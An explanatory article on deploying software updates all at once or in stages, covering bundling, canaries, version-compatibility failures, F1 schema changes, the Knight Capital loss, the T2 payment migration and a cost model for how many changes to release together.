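# Single-event and staged deployment of system updates

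## What single-event and staged deployment are

Deployment is the step that puts changed software into use. For example, an online service might handle one million sessions, or individual visits, a day, and its engineers might have twelve finished changes waiting, including several repairs, a redesigned payment page, and a new version of the database. A single-event deployment, also called a big bang or a cutover, moves every user or machine to the new state at one time, so the engineers would release all twelve changes to every user tonight. In a staged rollout, they would start with a small share of users, watch the results, and move on to larger shares, deciding after each group whether to continue or stop.

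Choosing between single-event and staged deployment involves two separate decisions, one about bundling and one about exposure. Bundling means putting several changes into one deployment event, however many users receive it at first. Exposure is the share of users, machines or traffic that a change has reached. The engineers can bundle all twelve changes and still expose only 5% of sessions to them, or they can send a single change to everybody. Bundling with limited exposure is ordinary practice at large operators. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, describes releases that bundle changes and go first to a small part of the traffic. It adds that teams that release more often have fewer changes in each bundle.

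How many people receive a system at once and how complete it is when they receive it are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse. In *Big-bang or phased-in approach*, Vandersluis (2003) compared two ways of bringing project-management software into a company. In his big-bang approach, a committee perfects the whole process and then moves everyone to it as fast as possible. In his phased approach, a small group starts with a half-formed process and improves it in use. He prefers phasing, based on his consulting work, but the two approaches differ in both the number of people involved and the completeness of the process, so we can't tell from his experience which difference mattered.

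Microsoft's 2025 annual Windows 11 update was a bundle released to users in stages, starting on 30 September, according to Windows Central's *Is your PC getting the Windows 11 2025 Update*. The table shows it alongside the other combinations.

| | Everyone at one time | Successively larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| **One change** | A shop corrects the opening hours on its website | A messaging app gives a new button to a few users, then to more, then to all |
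| **Many changes** | An office closes its old payroll system on Friday and opens a new one on Monday | Microsoft releases its annual Windows update gradually |

For the service with twelve changes, the choice of row affects how long deployment takes. If a rollout has four one-day stages, releasing all the changes in one bundle takes four days. Twelve separate rollouts take 48 days if the engineers follow Google's advice to test only one release at a time on live traffic so that the measurements do not contaminate each other. The longer schedule makes attribution easier, which means finding the change, or the combination of changes, that caused an observed effect. If errors jump after the bundle is released, the cause could be any of the twelve changes or an interaction, in which two or more changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

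### Installing software and activating it

Activation is the moment when installed software begins to behave in the new way, which can be weeks after installation. Firms use different terms. *Deployment and release strategies*, documentation from LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling activation, uses "deployment" for putting code in place and "release" for the moment when users get access to it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* uses "launch" only for new code that brings an externally visible change.

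Versions 24H2 and 25H2 of Windows 11, for example, have identical system files, according to Microsoft's *Feature update to Windows 11, version 25H2 by using an enablement package*. A monthly update installs the new features on 24H2 machines but leaves them inactive until a small package, which Microsoft likens to a "master switch", turns them on. Version 26H2 will arrive the same way, according to Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11, version 26H2 to the Release Preview Channel* (2026), though many of its features may already be familiar because monthly updates introduced them gradually. The version number is therefore a poor guide to what has changed in how a given PC behaves.

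Some systems have to separate installation from activation. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independently run computers keep in agreement. Nobody can install software on all of those computers at once, yet they must all apply the same rules at any given moment. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) listed the required software on 6 November and set the activation for 21:49:11 UTC on 3 December, which gave operators four weeks to install it. A bundle of protocol changes would then switch on everywhere, and any computer without the new software would lose its connection to the upgraded ones. The developers deliberately left later increases in data capacity out of the bundle. Two small configuration changes, on 9 December and 7 January, raised the limit on data packets per block from 9 to 15 and then to 21. Every user received each increase at once, so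 the capacity grew in stages but the users were not divided into groups. The next upgrade is planned in the same order. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) told operators to update their software before an activation on a test network scheduled for 6 October, while the date for the main network was still open.

Companies with many teams use the same arrangement for convenience. Adobe's *Release management in Experience Rollouts* describes teams that install code at their own pace, while users see no changes until one coordinated release.

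Staged installation can show that a package installs cleanly and leaves existing behaviour unchanged, but it cannot reveal faults in dormant code that has not yet run. If that code is then activated for everyone at once, users are exposed to those faults as they would be in a single-event deployment, however gradual the installation was. Rehearsing the activation elsewhere can reveal some of these faults beforehand. Fusaka, for example, had already gone live on three test networks before the announcement.

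### The common methods

A canary is a small group that receives a change first, so that engineers can find faults before the change reaches most users. Google treats the rest of the service as a control group and compares the canary with it. Engineers pause at each stage and monitor it for a soak period before they begin the next.

In a rolling upgrade, operators take machines out of service one or a few at a time, install the new version and put them back, until the whole fleet is updated. This can look just like a staged rollout, but unless operators check each machine or group before starting the next, it only spreads the same update over a longer time.

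Blue-green deployment uses two full copies of the production system. One serves users while engineers prepare the new version on the other, and then a router sends all incoming requests to the new copy. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), an article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends it partly because engineers can quickly roll back, or return users to the earlier version, by switching the router back. However, the old copy lacks any transactions that arrived after the switch unless the engineers fed them to both copies. Google notes that the arrangement also takes twice the resources. The same equipment can be used for a canary deployment if the router shifts traffic a few per cent at a time.

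A feature flag is a switch inside the software. According to Adobe's *Feature flags to enable and disable features*, the flag turns a function on or off while the program runs, without a new installation.

In parallel running, the old and new systems process the same work for a time while staff compare the results and users rely on only one of the systems. Google describes a similar method, traffic teeing, which copies live requests to the new version and discards its replies. But if both versions share a cache (a store of recent answers), the duplicate requests make the cache look more effective than it is and make any measurement of speed unreliable.

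Cutover is the step at which all users move from the old system to the new one, whether overnight or after months of running both systems in parallel. There is usually a point of no return near cutover, after which rolling back is impossible or costs more than repairing the new system.

### What each course costs

One event gets the disruption over sooner. Whether it makes the disruption smaller is another matter, and Brewer (2001), in *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services*, worked out the arithmetic for clusters of servers. He measured capacity as the amount of data a cluster can move per second, DQ, and wrote *u* for the time one machine needs for its upgrade. The capacity lost over the whole upgrade is then

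ΔDQ = *n* · *u* · (average DQ per machine) = DQ · *u*

for *n* machines, in whatever order the operators take them. Say there are four machines and each needs ten minutes. If all four restart together, the service is gone for ten minutes. If they go one at a time, a quarter of the capacity is missing for forty. Brewer's "big flip" upgrades half the machines, switches all traffic to them at once and then upgrades the other half, so half the capacity is missing for twenty minutes. Each course costs forty machine-minutes.

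Those forty minutes affect users differently depending on the method. At a quiet hour, three machines may well carry all the traffic, in which case the rolling upgrade causes users no downtime, whereas the simultaneous restart always causes some. But the rolling upgrade has a mixed-version period, when the old and new versions run together and exchange data, so the two must be compatible. Neither of the other courses has that requirement, though a canary does, and *Canary Release*, another article on Fowler's site, lists managing several versions at once as a drawback. Making the twelve changes separately also creates eleven partial versions between the old service and the finished one, and each has to work for real users while it is running.

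Brewer's calculation also assumes that the new version works. Suppose it has a fault that makes 20% of sessions fail, the figure in Google's worked example. Over a day, a release to everyone would cause 200,000 of the million sessions to fail. A 5% canary would expose 50,000 sessions, of which 10,000 would fail, or 1% of the total. On a chart of the whole service, a 1% error rate may look like ordinary noise, so the engineers have to plot the canary's errors separately to see the 20%.

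Small groups are also slow to find faults. In *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) use a simple model with 50 internal testers, a first stage of 1,000 users and a full user base of 10,000. The rate at which defects surface is proportional to the number of people using the software, so the first stage finds them 20 times as fast as the testers do, and full release 200 times as fast. Downtime depends on the share of users exposed and the time the repair takes. A defect that surfaces in the first stage therefore causes a tenth of the downtime it would cause after full release, but takes ten times as long to surface. They conclude that no single policy is likely to suit every organisation. They also acknowledge that the proportions are simplified, because testers try to break things and not every exposed user will encounter the failure.

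### Equal averages, unequal risk

Two plans can have the same expected loss but very different risks. In both, the million daily sessions form 100 groups of 10,000. In one plan, a shared cause has a 1% chance of bringing down every group at once. In the other, each group independently has a 1% chance of failing. Both plans lose an average of one group, or 10,000 sessions.

| | One shared cause | Independent causes |
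|---|---|---|
| **Average number of groups lost** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that no group fails** | 99% | 36.6% |
| **Chance that exactly one fails** | 0 | 37.0% |
| **Chance that five or more fail** | 1% | 0.34% |
| **Chance that all 100 fail** | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

Independent failures are better for an operator who can move users from a broken group to a working one, because the groups almost never all fail at once. But at least one group fails in 63% of cases. Where a single failure anywhere is a disaster, as with a leak of private records, a 1% chance that all groups fail together is preferable.

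Redundancy in computing depends on simultaneous failure being nearly impossible. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* describes two servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same day is 0.000001%. But servers that run the same software share the same limits and bugs, so a cause that stops one can stop the others.

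Dividing users into 100 groups does not make their failures independent if all the groups are to receive the same update. A staged rollout instead protects users by giving engineers a chance to stop. Suppose the update has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that would bring down any group that received it, and one group gets it first. If the engineers always notice the fault there, the worst outcome is the loss of one group. If they notice it nine times in ten and otherwise release to everyone, the chance of total failure is 0.1% and the average loss is about 0.11 groups, against 1 group for a single-event deployment. If they never notice it, the average loss is again 1 group, and staging only delays the failure. AWS therefore combines limits on the speed of a change with feedback loops.

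### The questions to settle

Someone with changes waiting has to answer these, roughly in this order:

1. Can the old and new versions run together for as long as a rollout would take?
2. How many of the changes should go into one event?
3. How large should each stage be, and how long should its soak period last?
4. Is any change so urgent that holding it back from most users would do more harm than a fault in it might?
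5. If everyone has to move at one time, what must be ready beforehand, who can call a halt, and where is the point of no return?
6. Is the thing being updated a learned system, such as a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules? If so, what else might the update alter besides its target?
7. Should several changes to such a model go into one new version, or into separate ones?
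8. How can its operator release the new model in stages, and withdraw it, when a bad answer may not register as an error at all?

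## Checking whether old and new versions can run together

A staged rollout is safe only if every mixture of versions it creates is safe. Engineers can't establish this by testing the old and new versions separately, because a fault may lie in what passes between them. Suppose each payment in the service with twelve waiting changes goes through three programs: one shows the payment page, one charges the card and one records the order. If the engineers roll out new versions of all three at the same time, a payment can meet any of eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), six of which are mixtures. An easy way to reduce the testing is to update the programs in a fixed order, finishing each one before starting the next. Then only four combinations occur, two of which are mixtures.

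In any mixture of versions, old and new software must each be able to read what the other writes. The new version's ability to read what the old one wrote is called backward compatibility. Forward compatibility, where old software can read what new software wrote, is harder to arrange because the programmers who wrote the old version did not know what the new format would look like. Rollback depends on forward compatibility, since the old software then has to open whatever the new version saved.

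### Stored data and network messages

Old and new software exchange data through storage or over the network. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes real bugs in both channels.

The stored-data bug was in Mesos, which divides the machines of a cluster among different jobs. Mesos saves checkpoints, which are records of its state that a later run can load. Checkpoints from version 0.22 had no ID field, but version 0.24 required one in every checkpoint it loaded, so every worker machine went down when operators upgraded. An old checkpoint on a single machine's disk was enough to cause the failure, even if the two versions never ran at the same time.

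The network bug was in Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many equal machines. These machines share information through short "gossip" messages, and a new release changed the format of an identifier in those messages. During a rolling upgrade, machines still on the old version received gossip from upgraded ones, began updating their record of the database's structure, and failed because they could not parse the identifier. All the old machines got stuck at that point, and the whole cluster stopped working. Two machines on default settings are enough to reproduce the bug.

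Two versions can also read the same data correctly but interpret it differently. In Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, an older client sent a request with one time setting left at "default". The newer server read the request correctly but interpreted "default" to mean that nothing would need the expiry time, so it left that value empty. The older software followed a different rule, and the system failed when it tried to use the empty value.

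### What 123 upgrade failures had in common

These bugs come from a sample of 123 that Zhang and colleagues drew from the public bug trackers of eight open-source systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Kafka, MapReduce, Mesos, YARN and ZooKeeper. They searched for resolved bugs with the word "upgrade" in the title or, for reports after 2018, anywhere in the text. They picked cases at random, and at least two people examined each. They kept only failures that need an upgrade to occur, excluding bugs that a fresh installation of the new version would also have.

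The failures were severe. Excluding Cassandra, which uses its own priority scale, developers gave 38% of them the top priority, "Blocker", compared with 10% of other bugs. 67% of the failures affected all or most users. An earlier study found a share of 24% for failures in general, but it covered a slightly different set of systems, so the comparison is rough. In 34 cases the whole cluster went down. Of the 112 bugs whose reports gave version numbers, 70 got past testing and were found only after release.

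Incompatibility between two versions caused 77 of the 123 failures, or 63%. The versions interacted through stored data in 60% of those cases and through network messages in 40%. Most of the remaining failures came from the upgrade process conflicting with an ordinary operation. For example, in HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of data on several machines, a program writing a file would wait 30 seconds for a machine that had announced a restart. That is long enough for a normal restart, but an upgrade usually takes longer, so the program marked the machine as bad and stopped sending it copies. On a small cluster, this could leave new data with too few copies to survive a disk failure.

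A full-stop upgrade, in which operators shut the whole system down and restart it on the new version, avoids only some of these failures, because the files on disk survive the shutdown and the new version has to read them. Zhang and colleagues found that 57% of the failures could occur in a full-stop upgrade, while the other 43% needed a rolling upgrade. Any failure that can occur in a full-stop upgrade can also occur in a rolling one, so stopping everything first prevents only the 43%. These percentages don't measure the relative risk of the two methods, because nobody counted how many upgrades of each kind succeeded.

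Stopping the whole system for an upgrade doesn't guarantee that operators can return to the old version either. When operators moved some databases from Cassandra 3.11.4 to 4.0, the new version failed to start because it no longer supported one of the old storage forms. Before failing, it had written log files in its own format. When the operators went back to 3.11.4, it crashed too because it could not read those files.

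The sample comes mostly from Cassandra and HDFS, which account for 82 of the 123 cases, while MapReduce accounts for only one. It may also miss failures that users never reported because they quietly went back to the old version, and closed commercial systems may fail differently. The study doesn't report how often upgrades fail. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, only seven were upgrade failures, so they seem to be a small but damaging share of all failures.

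None of the failures needed more than three machines to reproduce, close to 90% needed no special timing, and over 80% appeared between consecutive versions. A team can catch many of them on a small test cluster if the cluster starts on the old version, does some real work and then upgrades. It also helps to keep the cluster half-upgraded for longer than the real rollout would, and to roll it back, because the bugs show up only in those conditions.

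The eight systems mostly lacked tests of this kind, so Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DUPTester, that reuses a system's existing tests during an upgrade. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, but triggered only five of the 15 known failures they tried from their own sample.

### Searching for upgrade bugs automatically

Reused tests cover only situations that somebody has already thought of. Fuzzing avoids this limit by generating random inputs in bulk and continuing to vary the ones that produce something new, but it needs fast trials. A distributed database can carry out hundreds of thousands of ordinary operations in a second, whereas one upgrade takes tens of seconds or even minutes, so a fuzzer that upgraded after every trial would complete very few trials.

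*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) selects which trials to upgrade. It starts a small cluster on the old version and runs random commands on it. It monitors the in-memory data structures that are about to be written to disk, paying most attention to those whose definitions differ between the two versions. It then infers rules that have held in every trial so far, such as "this field is never empty". A trial that breaks one of these rules has produced a new kind of data, so UpFuzz performs the upgrade and saves the trial as a starting point for more variations. It often skips the upgrade for trials that show nothing new.

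After each upgrade, the tool checks for crashes and error messages. It also compares the results that the two versions return for the same queries, because some of these bugs cause neither a crash nor an error message. In one known case, a query to Cassandra 2.2 correctly returned one row, but after an upgrade to 3.0 the same query returned two. This happened only if a user had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block.

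UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, systems in which people report only one or two such bugs a year on average. Six of the 15 crash the cluster, and four lose or corrupt data. Developers had confirmed eight of the 15 by publication. UpFuzz found seven only when its analysis of stored structures was switched on, so random testing alone would probably have missed them. The experiments used full-stop upgrades on clusters of one or three machines, so they tested compatibility through stored data but not through the messages that old and new machines exchange during a rolling upgrade.

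### One server out of eight

Old and new versions can also end up running together by accident, when someone wrongly believes a rollout has finished. Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. This account follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

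The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for retail investors' orders. Knight wrote code for it in its order router, the system that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few of the router's servers at a time, over several days. A technician failed to copy it to the last of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

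On 1 August, orders carrying the flag arrived at all eight servers. Seven had the new code and processed them correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg. That function had once counted the shares it traded so it could stop when an order was full, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in four million trades covering more than 397 million shares.

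Knight installed the update in stages over several days but did not stage its activation. The retail programme opened for every server on the same morning, so the gradual installation gave no warning of how the flag would work in use. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff did not act on them.

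Returning to old software is safe only if its inputs also return to their old form. In one attempt to stop the orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag and started Power Peg, which was still present on those servers.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Using a different flag might also have averted it, because that flag would not have triggered a dangerous function in the old code, though the eighth server would still have lacked the code to handle retail orders properly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

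The bug trackers that Zhang and colleagues studied would be unlikely to contain a case like Knight's, because a forgotten server is an operator's mistake rather than a bug in a published program. *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009) used data on upgrade faults in business systems and found that errors in the upgrade procedure were the leading cause of failure. An operator therefore needs to check both that the versions are compatible and that each machine has the version the plan assumes.

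### Splitting an incompatible change into compatible steps

Engineers can often make an incompatible change stageable by splitting it into steps, each of which is compatible with the one before. The usual name for this is expand and contract. Say the order-recording program stores a delivery address as one line of text, and a new version needs the street and the postcode in separate fields. The change then goes like this:

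1. Add the new fields to the database and leave them empty. The running version ignores them.
2. Roll out a version that writes every address in both forms but still reads the old one.
3. When every server writes both forms, copy the existing addresses into the new fields.
4. Roll out a version that reads the new form and still writes both.
5. Roll out a version that reads and writes only the new form.
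6. Delete the old field.

The order of these steps matters. If copying began while one server still wrote only the old form, a customer could correct her address just after it was copied, and the new fields would keep the wrong one. If step 5 started too early, a server that had stopped writing the old form would share the database with one that still read it, and a parcel could go to the customer's old address.

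At most steps, engineers can return to the previous version without losing anything. Once step 5 begins, the old field starts to go out of date, so they can return only to the version from step 4. After they delete the field in step 6, they can't go back. This approach is safer but slower. It takes three rollouts, or twelve days if each has four one-day stages, while a single incompatible release would have taken four days in stages or one night all at once.

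Similarly, every machine has to be able to read a new message format before any machine sends it. In one of the HDFS bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers had added a required field to a message. Old machines did not send that field, so the new machines rejected their messages during a rolling upgrade. Making such a field optional avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues also recommend putting a version number in any message that may pass between versions, and changing the number whenever the format changes, which Kafka's developers once failed to do.

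### Google's F1 database

F1, the database that stores the data for Google's advertising business, shows why the steps have to be so small. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, by Rae, Rollins and colleagues, describes hundreds of servers that read and write one shared store. Each server holds its own copy of the schema, the description of the database's tables and columns. Google cannot switch all the servers to a new schema at the same moment because F1 has no reliable list of which ones are running. It also cannot take the database offline, because advertising revenue depends on it.

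Adding an index, a separate list that lets the database find rows quickly, can corrupt the database if some servers have the new schema while others still have the old one. Suppose a server with the new schema inserts a row and adds an entry for it to the index. A server with the old schema then deletes the row but leaves the entry, because its schema has no index. The index now points to a row that doesn't exist, and the damage remains after every server has moved to the new schema.

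F1 avoids this by adding two intermediate states between *absent*, where the index doesn't exist, and *public*, where servers use it for everything. In the *delete-only* state, a server removes index entries when it deletes or changes rows, but never creates or reads any. In the *write-only* state, it creates and removes entries but still doesn't read them. Once all the servers are in the write-only state, a background job adds the missing entries for older rows, which is called a backfill. The index becomes public only after the backfill finishes.

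The table shows what happens when servers in two different states share the data.

| States in use together | Result |
|---|---|
| **Absent and delete-only** | Safe, because no server creates entries |
| **Delete-only and write-only** | Safe, because both remove entries and neither reads them |
| **Write-only and public, after the backfill** | Safe, because both keep the index complete |
| **Absent and write-only** | A server without the index deletes a row and leaves its entry behind |
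| **Delete-only and public** | One server adds a row with no entry, and searches on the other miss it |
| **Absent and public** | Both faults can occur |

Only neighbouring states are safe together. If three successive versions were in use during this change, the first and third would be an unsafe pair, so F1 permits at most two at once. It could not require a single version, because servers load each new schema at slightly different times. Rae and colleagues note that a protocol for more than two is possible, but they judged that it would be much harder to reason about and of little use.

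To enforce the limit, F1 gives each server a lease that lets it use its copy of the schema for a few minutes. The server has to check for a new schema before the lease runs out, and it shuts down if it can't. The common store also rejects any write that relies on an expired schema. Administrators wait at least one lease period between successive schemas, so a typical change that needs no backfill takes 10 to 20 minutes.

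The method worked in production, where Google used it to make 19 schema changes on roughly 1,500 servers over about ten weeks. While a change was in progress, the median write time rose 67%, from 107 to 179 milliseconds, but the median read time rose only 3.5%. Writing a formal proof also exposed two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running.

F1's administrators applied all waiting schema changes together twice a week, so that several could share a single backfill. Each change still passed through its own intermediate states. The design of CockroachDB (2015), another distributed database, used the same intermediate states and two-version limit, and its rules forbid a jump from delete-only to public.

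### Keeping each request on one version

Engineers can sometimes avoid mixing old and new programs by using an atomic rollout, in which one version serves each request from start to finish. This uses the same equipment as blue-green deployment, but the router chooses the old or new set of programs for each payment and labels the payment accordingly. Each program then passes the payment only to the next program in the same set. The example at the start of this section then has two combinations to test instead of eight.

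*Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* argues that because rolling upgrades are not atomic, they can break unknown dependencies between programs.

An atomic rollout can still expose the new version in stages, because only the handling of each request has to be atomic. If the operators want to protect a customer's whole visit, the router has to keep sending that customer to the same set. Otherwise a page from the new version may submit its form to the old one.

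The method doesn't prevent problems with shared storage. If both sets of programs use the same database, the new set can save an address that the old set can't read, so the engineers still need the expand-and-contract steps. A similar problem occurs when one version puts work in a queue and another picks it up. F1 could not have used the method for its schema changes, because a client may connect to a different server for each statement within one transaction. The Cassandra machines in the gossip bug could not have used it either, because they have to talk to each other to form one database.

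### Two ways to change one payment standard

Banks changed their payment messages to a new format, ISO 20022, which carries more data than the old one. Swift, the network over which banks send each other payment instructions, let the two formats coexist. The Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro countries, instead moved its own payment system to the new format in a single weekend.

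Societe Generale's *T2/T2S consolidation* (2023) gave Swift's timetable as it stood in April 2023. Banks would adopt the new messages between March 2023 and November 2025, after which the old ones would cease to exist. Old and new versions were therefore planned to run together for 32 months. A long overlap makes sense because Swift connects banks around the world, each with its own software and budget, and nobody could close them all for a weekend to switch together. But it creates work for the banks, because one that has moved still has to deal with others that haven't. Somebody must maintain both formats or translate between them, and translating into the older format can lose details that it has no room for.

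The Eurosystem's payment system settles large payments between banks one by one, across accounts at the central banks. Its previous version, TARGET2, handled an average of €2.2 trillion a day, according to The Paypers. The Eurosystem moved to its successor, T2, from Friday 17 to Monday 20 March 2023 (ECB, *Successful launch of new T2 wholesale payment system*, 2023). A bank's balance can't be available for spending in two systems at once, which is a strong reason to move every account together, just as Ethereum's computers have to change their rules at the same moment. The Eurosystem also ran the system, so it could set a date for everyone.

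But a common date has to suit the participants who are least ready. The Eurosystem postponed its launch by four months from 21 November 2022 to improve the system's stability and give users time to prepare, according to Arthur Cox's *T2 (replacing TARGET2) will go-live on 20 March 2023*. Vixio's *T2* (2022) reported that the ECB cited technical and geopolitical issues. Banks that were ready in November had to wait. Over the migration weekend, payments teams across Europe carried out final checks with experts on standby, according to Commerzbank's *Migration success and lessons learned*. On the first day, T2 settled around 400,000 transactions, about the usual number. It closed late that evening, and the operators found and fixed the cause.

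The Eurosystem accepted a four-month delay and one tense weekend, while Swift's members accepted almost three years of handling two formats. But the Eurosystem's project was larger. Swift's members were changing only a message format, and the Eurosystem was also introducing a new settlement system and a new tool for managing banks' balances. It did not launch everything at once, however. Finextra's *Go-live of the T2-T2S consolidation project confirmed* reported that the ECB would activate T2's billing only after the launch, to allow more time for testing.

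## Choosing how many changes to put in one event

Once the engineers know which versions can safely run together, they can decide how many changes to release at a time. The twelve waiting changes could go out as one bundle, in a few groups, or as twelve separate releases.

When an update contains only a few changes, engineers can find the cause of a problem faster, because they have fewer changes to check and whoever wrote the code probably still remembers it. Rolling back a small update also removes fewer working changes. If engineers roll back a bundle of twelve because one is faulty, users also lose the eleven changes that worked.

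The case for bundling is that every event involves some work and disruption, however many changes it contains. Operators may have to take the service offline, staff have to be on hand, users have to learn a changed screen, and testers run much the same checks for one change as for twelve. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, says organisations let changes pile up partly because handing work from developers to testers and then to operators takes a fixed amount of effort each time. Frequent releases can also interrupt users. The UK Home Office's *Deploy little and often* (2024) recommends small deployments to government engineers but warns that a release may disrupt an operation that a user has in progress.

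### An illustrative model

A simple model, with invented dollar figures, illustrates how these costs trade off. Each event has a fixed cost *c* and contains *k* changes, each with an independent chance *p* of being faulty. If any change is faulty, the engineers withdraw the whole event, and every sound change they withdraw costs *h* in delay and repeated work. The model leaves out the damage from the fault itself, which is assumed to be the same however the engineers group the changes.

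Each change's share of the fixed cost is *c*/*k*. A sound change gets withdrawn if any of its *k* − 1 companions is faulty, which has a chance of about *p*(*k* − 1) when *kp* is small. So, approximately,

cost per change = *c*/*k* + *p*(*k* − 1)*h*

The first term falls as the bundle grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two rates of change cancel out, at *c*/*k*² = *ph*, so

best *k* = √(*c*/(*ph*))

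Suppose 1% of changes are faulty and withdrawing a sound change costs $20,000. The best bundle then has about three changes if an event costs $2,000, and ten if it costs $20,000. The table also shows the chance that a bundle contains at least one faulty change, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Changes per event | Chance of a faulty bundle | Cost per change if an event costs $2,000 | Cost per change if an event costs $20,000 |
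|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| **3** | 3.0% | $1,067 | $7,067 |
| **5** | 4.9% | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| **10** | 9.6% | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| **12** | 11.4% | $2,367 | $3,867 |
| **20** | 18.2% | $3,900 | $4,800 |

If events are cheap, releasing the twelve waiting changes in four groups of three would cost $12,800 in total, compared with $24,000 for twelve separate releases and $28,400 for a single bundle. If events are expensive, the single bundle would cost $46,400 and the separate releases would cost $240,000.

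Rough figures are enough for the engineers to use this, because with the expensive event, a bundle of five or twenty costs only about a quarter more per change than the best bundle of ten. Because of the square root, an event that costs ten times as much justifies a bundle only about three times as large. A high fixed cost therefore doesn't justify bundling without limit. Ethereum's developers have to get every operator to install new software for each upgrade, but they have still split one upgrade into two.

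Several things that the model leaves out can move the answer:

- **Waiting.** Finished changes are worth nothing to users until the event. Suppose the engineers finish one change a day and each day of waiting costs $400 per change. In a bundle of *k*, the average change waits (*k* − 1)/2 days, and the best bundle for the expensive event shrinks from ten changes to about seven.
- **Removing one change alone.** If the engineers can switch off the faulty change with a feature flag and leave the rest running, *h* is close to zero and large bundles become much cheaper.
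- **Unequal risk.** One risky change endangers all its companions. Say the new database has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the engineers are thinking of adding it to a bundle of nine ordinary changes. The expected cost of withdrawing the nine because of the database is $18,000, and that of withdrawing the database because of one of the nine is about $1,800. The total of $19,800 almost equals the $20,000 cost of a separate event. If a separate event cost only $2,000, the database should clearly have its own.

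The fixed work each deployment requires can also change with practice. A team that deploys twice a year has little reason to automate, so each deployment stays slow and laborious, which seems to justify deploying only twice a year. DORA describes one goal of continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready to release at any time, as changing the economics of deployment so that small batches become viable.

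### Searching a bundle for the fault

A larger bundle takes longer to search for a faulty change, but the number of tests grows slowly if engineers can search by halves. They test half of the changes. If the fault appears, it is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other. They then split the half that contains the fault and repeat. Finding one faulty change among twelve takes at most four tests this way, compared with up to eleven if the engineers test the changes one by one. Among 1,000 changes, the maximums are ten and 999. If each test takes a day on a canary, halving saves up to a week for the twelve changes. The saving matters more when tests are expensive, as they can be when the bundle consists of changes to an AI model's training.

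Searching by halves in this way assumes that a single change causes the fault. Suppose changes 3 and 9 each work alone but fail together. The engineers test changes 1 to 6 and then 7 to 12, and both halves pass even though the full bundle fails. A safer method is to keep the changes in a fixed order and start every test group at change 1. Changes 1 to 6 pass, 1 to 9 fail, and 1 to 8 pass, so adding change 9 triggers the fault. To find the change it conflicts with, the engineers first check that change 9 works by itself. They then keep it in place and search the first eight by halves, which takes three more tests.

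Both methods need a test that shows the fault reliably, because after one false pass the engineers will search the wrong half. Each partial bundle must also be able to run without the other changes. If change 7 uses a database field that change 2 creates, a test of changes 7 to 12 alone will fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

### Separating changes does not remove interactions

Changes released weeks apart can still interact, because the finished system contains all of them. Twelve changes form 66 pairs, and all 66 are present at the end whether the engineers released the changes in one night or over 48 days. Separate releases reveal any interactions in sequence. The second change can interact with one earlier change in the set, and the twelfth with eleven. If a fault appears straight after the ninth release, the ninth change is probably involved, but it could be interacting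 with any of the previous eight or with something much older. At Knight Capital, the two changes that interacted were seven years apart.

When changes are released separately, the versions in between can also be faulty, even if the finished system is sound. Suppose one change removes the address check from the payment page and another adds the check to the program that charges the card. The two changes are harmless together, but if the first goes out a week before the second, the service accepts bad addresses for that week. To catch both problems, the engineers can test all twelve changes together before the first release and then test each combination the sequence will create.

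Some effects are also too small to see in any single release. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*, give a hypothetical example in which each update uses an extra 0.05% of processor capacity. Nobody would reject an update for that, but 100 such updates a week would add 260% in a year. They recommend tracking the total continuously, since no individual developer sees it.

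### What happened at firms that release small changes

Facebook and OANDA, a currency-trading firm with about 80 developers, practised continuous deployment, in which developers release small updates as soon as they have tested them. Savor and colleagues, several of whom worked at the two firms, studied Facebook's records of more than a million code changes and over 4,750 failures from 2008 to mid-2014. Facebook had sorted the failures into three levels of severity.

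When Facebook's monthly failures are plotted against the number of deployments, the trend lines rise by only 0.4 critical failures, 1.3 medium ones and 6.1 minor ones for every 1,000 additional deployments. In the same period, the company's development staff grew 20-fold and its code base 50-fold, while the amount of code each developer shipped stayed roughly constant.

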